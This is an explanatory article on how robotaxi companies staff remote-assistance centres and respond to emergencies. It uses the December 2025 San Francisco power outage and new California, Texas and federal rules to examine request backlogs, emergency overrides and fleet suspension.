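In Santa Monica, the agent called for help before moving the car, which seems the right order. The child had already walked away, and a person chose to move the car, whereas after the Cruise crash in San Francisco the robotaxi moved by itself with a woman underneath. The preliminary account doesn't establish what the agent could see around the car, how long the call took to make, or whether the agent consulted anyone before moving the car. Those details would help other companies more than the fact that the agent called.

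The American telephone system normally routes a 911 call by the caller's location, so an agent about 2,000 miles from the vehicle needs another way to reach the right emergency centre. The agent must also describe a place they have probably never visited, which is easier if the screen shows a street address as well as a dot on a map.

### Why ordinary staffing fails

One agent could handle the Santa Monica collision because it involved one car. Problems arise when many cars need help for the same reason.

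Suppose 70 agents are on duty, the number Waymo gave for February 2026, and each request takes 30 seconds. They can answer 140 requests a minute. If an average of 60 arrive per minute on an ordinary day, and the cars send them independently, the number typically varies by about eight from one minute to the next. More than 140 would practically never arrive in one minute, so a manager could reasonably conclude that the centre had twice the staff it needed.

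In a power cut, hundreds of cars reach dark traffic lights at the same time, so their requests for help are no longer independent. If 200 requests arrive each minute and only 140 are answered, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one waits more than four minutes for an answer.

In practice the queue would level off, because a waiting car doesn't reach another dark signal. Suppose there are 1,000 cars and each sends a request after every five minutes of driving, which produces the 200 requests a minute. Once about 300 cars are stopped in the road, waiting or getting an answer, the other 700 send only 140 requests a minute, which the agents can handle. The queue would then look stable in the control room even though three in ten cars were stopped.

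Congestion can make this worse. If crowded junctions are harder to judge and requests take 45 seconds on average, the agents can answer only 93 a minute, and more than half of the cars end up waiting.

Thirty extra agents working at the original speed could keep up with 200 requests a minute. Eliminating 60 requests a minute would have the same effect, and a prepared company could do it much faster than it could find 30 trained people on a Saturday.

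### The San Francisco power outage

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle of junctions, according to Fortune. Tyler Cervini, a resident, counted five Waymo cars crowding the junction outside his home. His Uber driver had to swerve through them to reach him.

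The cars were already designed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time, a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

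Waymo also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That total shows the driving software could usually handle them, but it doesn't include how many cars got stuck or for how long. The outage also affected cellular networks, according to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles*. A poor connection could have delayed some answers even if an agent had been free for every car.

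Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That fits the queue arithmetic, although the software was designed to make the cars send requests. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. She and Koopman both favor extra permit requirements for companies whose fleets pass a certain size.

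A backup centre helps only if it adds people. If its staff already answer requests every day, they are already counted in the 70, and switching calls to them adds no capacity. The centre would also need to be outside the disaster area. Koopman worries about an earthquake, which could cut the power and the phone network while fire engines need the same streets as the vehicles.

### Proceeding without an answer

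To reduce the number of requests, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. According to Axios, Waymo attorney Allison Drutchas told a federal safety forum in March 2026 that the company had also learned to identify areas or times when a car should "trust its opinion and proceed" without a reply from remote assistance. The car would still treat the junction as a four-way stop and yield to other traffic.

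A remote person would no longer review those crossings. This is reasonable when a car has already selected an action and is requesting confirmation. It would be reckless when the car can't determine whether the way is clear, and even more so when the request concerns a school bus. The permission to proceed should therefore apply to one kind of request, in one area, for a limited time.

Even then, several things could go wrong:

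- The signal may be working, but glare or a parked lorry hides it. A report of an outage in the area makes a dark signal more believable, and could lead the car to drive through a red light that it failed to detect.
- A police officer may be directing traffic, as officers did at many junctions in San Francisco. Their gestures override the four-way stop, and the car has to recognise them.
- Other drivers may not stop. A car that takes its turn correctly can still be hit by someone who hasn't noticed that the lights are out.
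- The power may return while the car is still following the outage rule.

The 7,000 crossings provide some reassurance, but even if none of them led to a crash, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about one crash in 2,300 crossings, or three in another outage of the same size. People had also confirmed some of the crossings, so the record doesn't show how the cars would have done alone.

Stopping also has risks. A car stopped in the middle of a junction forces others to swerve and may block an ambulance. When a traffic signal is clearly dark, crossing slowly and carefully seems better than waiting for an unknown time. If the car detects a person in the road directing traffic, it should still ask for help and wait outside the junction. Agents would have time for these harder cases because they would no longer handle the routine ones.

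### Staffing, drills and shift changes

The most detailed guidance on running such a centre comes from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025) draws on visits to leading robotaxi operations centres and on practice in fields such as aviation and healthcare. It collects good practice, with contributions from industry partners, but doesn't measure whether that practice prevents accidents.

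Rudin and colleagues recommend staffing ratios that fit the work and can change with conditions. A company can start from the workload, for example by assigning 100 agents to handle 200 requests a minute. Or it can start from an outcome, such as no car blocking a junction for more than a minute, and work out the staff and software needed to achieve it. The second method is more likely to expose a problem with simultaneous requests, because averaging the workload hides it.

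A fixed ratio is simpler to enforce. An early draft of Senate Bill 1246, a robotaxi law California has since passed, would have required one remote driver or assistant for every three vehicles. For a fleet of 3,000, that means 1,000 people on duty, about 14 times as many as Waymo had. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the ratio was unrelated to how often vehicles request help. The objection is fair, but a ratio based on ordinary request rates would also have failed in San Francisco, because staffing needs to match the number of requests that could arrive together on a very bad day.

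Rudin and colleagues also want every centre to have a plan for continuing its work during a disruption, including an alternate site, replacement staff and protection against cyberattacks. They divide incident response into preparation, detection and analysis, containment, recovery, and a review afterwards. In a power cut, containment could mean sending no more cars into the affected area while agents deal with those already there.

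Companies need to practise these plans. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for test vehicles requires a manufacturer's safety case, its structured argument that the system is safe enough, to describe how it tests its incident response. Simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises all count. A drill with a single collision would test whether the phone numbers work, but not how agents handle a queue of requests. A better drill would send agents 200 simulated requests a minute, cut one of the communication links, and record how long the duty manager took to suspend service.

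Shift changes are another weak point, because an incident can last longer than a shift. Rudin and colleagues recommend a single main point of contact, aligned shift schedules, and breaks or side tasks to keep staff focused. Aligned shifts help people who work together understand events the same way, but if everyone leaves at once, no one on duty will remember how the incident began. A short overlap between shifts would solve this. The outgoing team should hand over a list of stopped cars, closed areas and when each closure expires, and anything it has promised the police.

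The MITRE paper proposes ten measures of a centre's performance, including the response time for stopped vehicles, disruptions to emergency responders, collisions involving remote assistance, and how long the fleet takes to comply with an order to avoid an area. Companies should publish figures for their worst hours as well as averages, because an average can hide long delays. If a centre answered 50,000 requests in five seconds each and another 2,000 in ten minutes each, its average response time would be only 28 seconds.

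### How police and firefighters take control

Emergency crews often meet a robotaxi before its company knows anything is wrong. Axios reports that some Zoox robotaxis in Las Vegas got stuck in an area blocked by police activity, and that clearing them took about ten minutes even with remote help.

California's rules now specify how crews can reach a company and what its staff must be able to do. The deployment rules in California DMV's *Order to Adopt* apply from 1 July 2026 to Level 4 and 5 vehicles weighing less than 10,001 lb when fully loaded. Manufacturers must certify that the following arrangements exist.

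1. A dedicated emergency telephone line operates whenever a vehicle is on a public road. Remote staff who know the vehicle's situation answer within 30 seconds.
2. Someone near the vehicle can speak to those staff through a two-way voice device, and also reaches them within 30 seconds.
3. The staff can immobilise the vehicle, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs.
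4. If the vehicle has an override system, police and firefighters can use it to immobilise or move the vehicle, and the manufacturer trains them to do so.

The California DMV's April announcement listed access to manual override systems among the requirements, but under the adopted text a vehicle without such a system can comply through its remote staff. Crews dealing with such a vehicle would need the telephone line, the remote staff and the network all to work at once. The rules do require a redundant communications network for monitoring driverless vehicles, which should help when one mobile network fails.

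The manufacturer must also give crews a plan for handling the vehicle in emergencies and traffic stops, including how to remove it from the road, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A firefighter at a burning building won't read a manual, so the useful parts are the telephone number and the way to stop the car from moving, which could fit on a label.

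To clear a whole area, an official sends an emergency geofencing message, which identifies the place by address, junction or coordinates. Both dispatchers and crews at the scene can send one. The closure lasts as long as the official specifies.

The manufacturer's two-minute limit covers only directing the fleet to leave or avoid the area. An earlier draft seemed stricter, but the department changed the definition to match state law after companies and others objected that it went further, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. A car may take much longer than two minutes to get out, so a company could meet the deadline while its cars sat in traffic inside the closed area. In an outage like San Francisco's, cars waiting for permission to cross dark junctions might not be able to leave at all. The department can still restrict or suspend a company whose vehicles violate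 the closure.

Cities also need to request the information required to start sending these messages before an emergency such as an earthquake, because a manufacturer has 30 business days to give it to an official.

### Sleeping passengers and false alarms

Easier access to emergency services also leads to more unnecessary calls. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a robotaxi on his way home late at night and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right, according to The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026).

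Someone watching an unresponsive passenger through a cabin camera can't shake him, as a taxi driver would, and may be unable to tell whether he is asleep or has taken an overdose. If one unresponsive passenger in 200 were seriously ill, calling 911 for all of them would produce 199 unnecessary callouts for each useful one, while never calling would leave the ill passenger without help.

Before calling emergency services, the company can try to get a response from the passenger by turning up the cabin lights, playing a loud message, and having an agent speak to them by name while the car pulls over somewhere safe. If the passenger doesn't respond within a minute or so, the agent should call. If there are signs of injury or difficulty breathing, the agent should call immediately. The agent should also describe what the camera shows, because a dispatcher can respond differently to "not answering,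 but breathing and shifting in his seat" than to "not moving".

A company shouldn't penalize staff for a reasonable emergency call that turns out to be unnecessary. If it did, they would learn to wait, and one late call would hurt the company more than all the avoided calls helped it. But a company that makes dozens of needless calls a week is relying on the fire department for work it should do itself, such as waking passengers.

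### New rules in California, Texas and Washington

California's April rules still allowed a company to answer the telephone promptly but send nobody. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, Conklin (2026) argued for Senate Bill 1246 on behalf of the state's cities, pointing out that existing law didn't require companies to help at the scene of an accident or obstruction.

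The bill is now law. It allows fines of up to $10,000 when a vehicle obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, and its requirements for remote drivers and local support take effect in 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The version sent to the governor would guarantee crews a contact at the scene, let them have a vehicle disabled on request, and require companies to tell cities where their vehicles are during a system-wide failure, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office. This location information would have been useful to city staff in San Francisco, who needed to know which junctions were blocked.

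Thirty minutes is a long time for a fire engine to wait, and the ten-minute obstruction in Las Vegas would have been well under that limit. The fine is more likely to discourage companies from abandoning a broken car than to make them respond faster to one that is briefly in the way.

A mid-2026 version of the bill, summarised by CalMatters, required enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. This addresses only part of the problem, because a company with 200 video links and 70 agents would have too few agents to use them all. The same version required companies to dispatch local technicians immediately after a crash or a request from an emergency official. An early draft required technicians to respond within ten minutes, a limit the Reason Foundation criticised for ignoring distance and traffic. The later wording is easier to comply with but sets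 no deadline for arrival.

Other authorities have responded to similar incidents. New Texas regulations will require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). In July, NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, told developers to attend meetings by the end of the month and present solutions (Leong, *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, 2026). Emergency-service leaders had told the agency that the performance of driverless fleets, particularly Waymo's, seemed to be "backsliding". Representative Kevin Mullin has introduced a bill for national standards (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

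| Measure | Date | What it requires | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| California deployment rules | Adopted 28 April 2026; emergency provisions from 1 July | Answers within 30 seconds, remote power to immobilise or move a vehicle, directions to the fleet within two minutes | Regulation |
| California Senate Bill 1246 | Passed in 2026; support duties from 2028 | Remote-driver and local-support standards, with fines for long obstructions | State law |
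| Texas rules | Reported in June 2026 | Licences, emergency response plans, stronger oversight | State regulation |
| NHTSA's call to developers | July 2026 | Meetings by the end of July to present solutions | Federal demand |
| AV Emergency Response Coordination Act | Introduced in July 2026 | National standards to keep vehicles from impeding emergency work | Federal bill |

The complaints of "backsliding" deserve attention even though they aren't measurements. Crews could be right that the problem is getting worse even if a company is right that its cars are improving, because a growing fleet can block more fire engines in total. Obstructions per million miles would help show whether the cars are improving, but a fire department has to plan for the total number of obstructions.

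### Suspending a fleet and restarting it

A company can suspend a fleet much faster than a regulator can. In the illustrative figures, if a queue grows by 60 a minute, the wait would reach one minute in under two and a half minutes. The manager on duty therefore needs authority to stop new trips without calling a meeting, although an order to halt cars already on the road should still need a second person's approval.

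Koopman argued that Waymo should have stopped service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Waymo paused service on Saturday evening, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. The company said that most passengers had completed their trips by then. Stopping at the first sign of trouble would have kept more cars out of the junctions, but people like Cervini, whose train wasn't running, would have had one less way to travel.

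The company has useful options between full service and a complete shutdown. With 1,000 cars each sending a request every five minutes, 70 agents can support at most 700 moving cars, with no time to spare. Cutting the fleet to 350 would use half the agents' capacity and leave the rest for clearing the queue. The company could also operate only in districts that still have power.

Suspending a fleet has to include parking the cars somewhere sensible, because cars that stop where they are can end up in a dangerous place, as robotaxis did on a ring road in Wuhan.

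Regulators can impose similar steps. The California DMV's deployment rules let it reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a person in each vehicle. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but can act at once if there is an imminent hazard, meaning that a severe injury is substantially likely before an investigation could finish. The company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

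Police who see a robotaxi break a traffic law can issue a notice to the company, which must forward it to the department. The company normally has 72 hours to do so, or 24 if the officer marks the notice as dangerous. That may be fast enough to reveal a pattern of bad driving, but it is far too slow for a fault that is spreading through a fleet the same day.

To have a restriction lifted, the company must satisfy the department that it has addressed the deficiency. The rules don't prescribe a test. After a backlog, a sensible test would be to replay the requests from the day of the failure and show that the new software and staffing can handle them, then restart with a small part of the fleet.

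A company that suspends its own service can set its own conditions for restarting. Waymo resumed service on Sunday afternoon, although the utility was still restoring power to thousands of customers on Monday. On Tuesday, Waymo said its software update for outages was still in progress. The restart therefore seems to have depended on fewer signals being dark, and a second large power cut that week might have produced the same queue.
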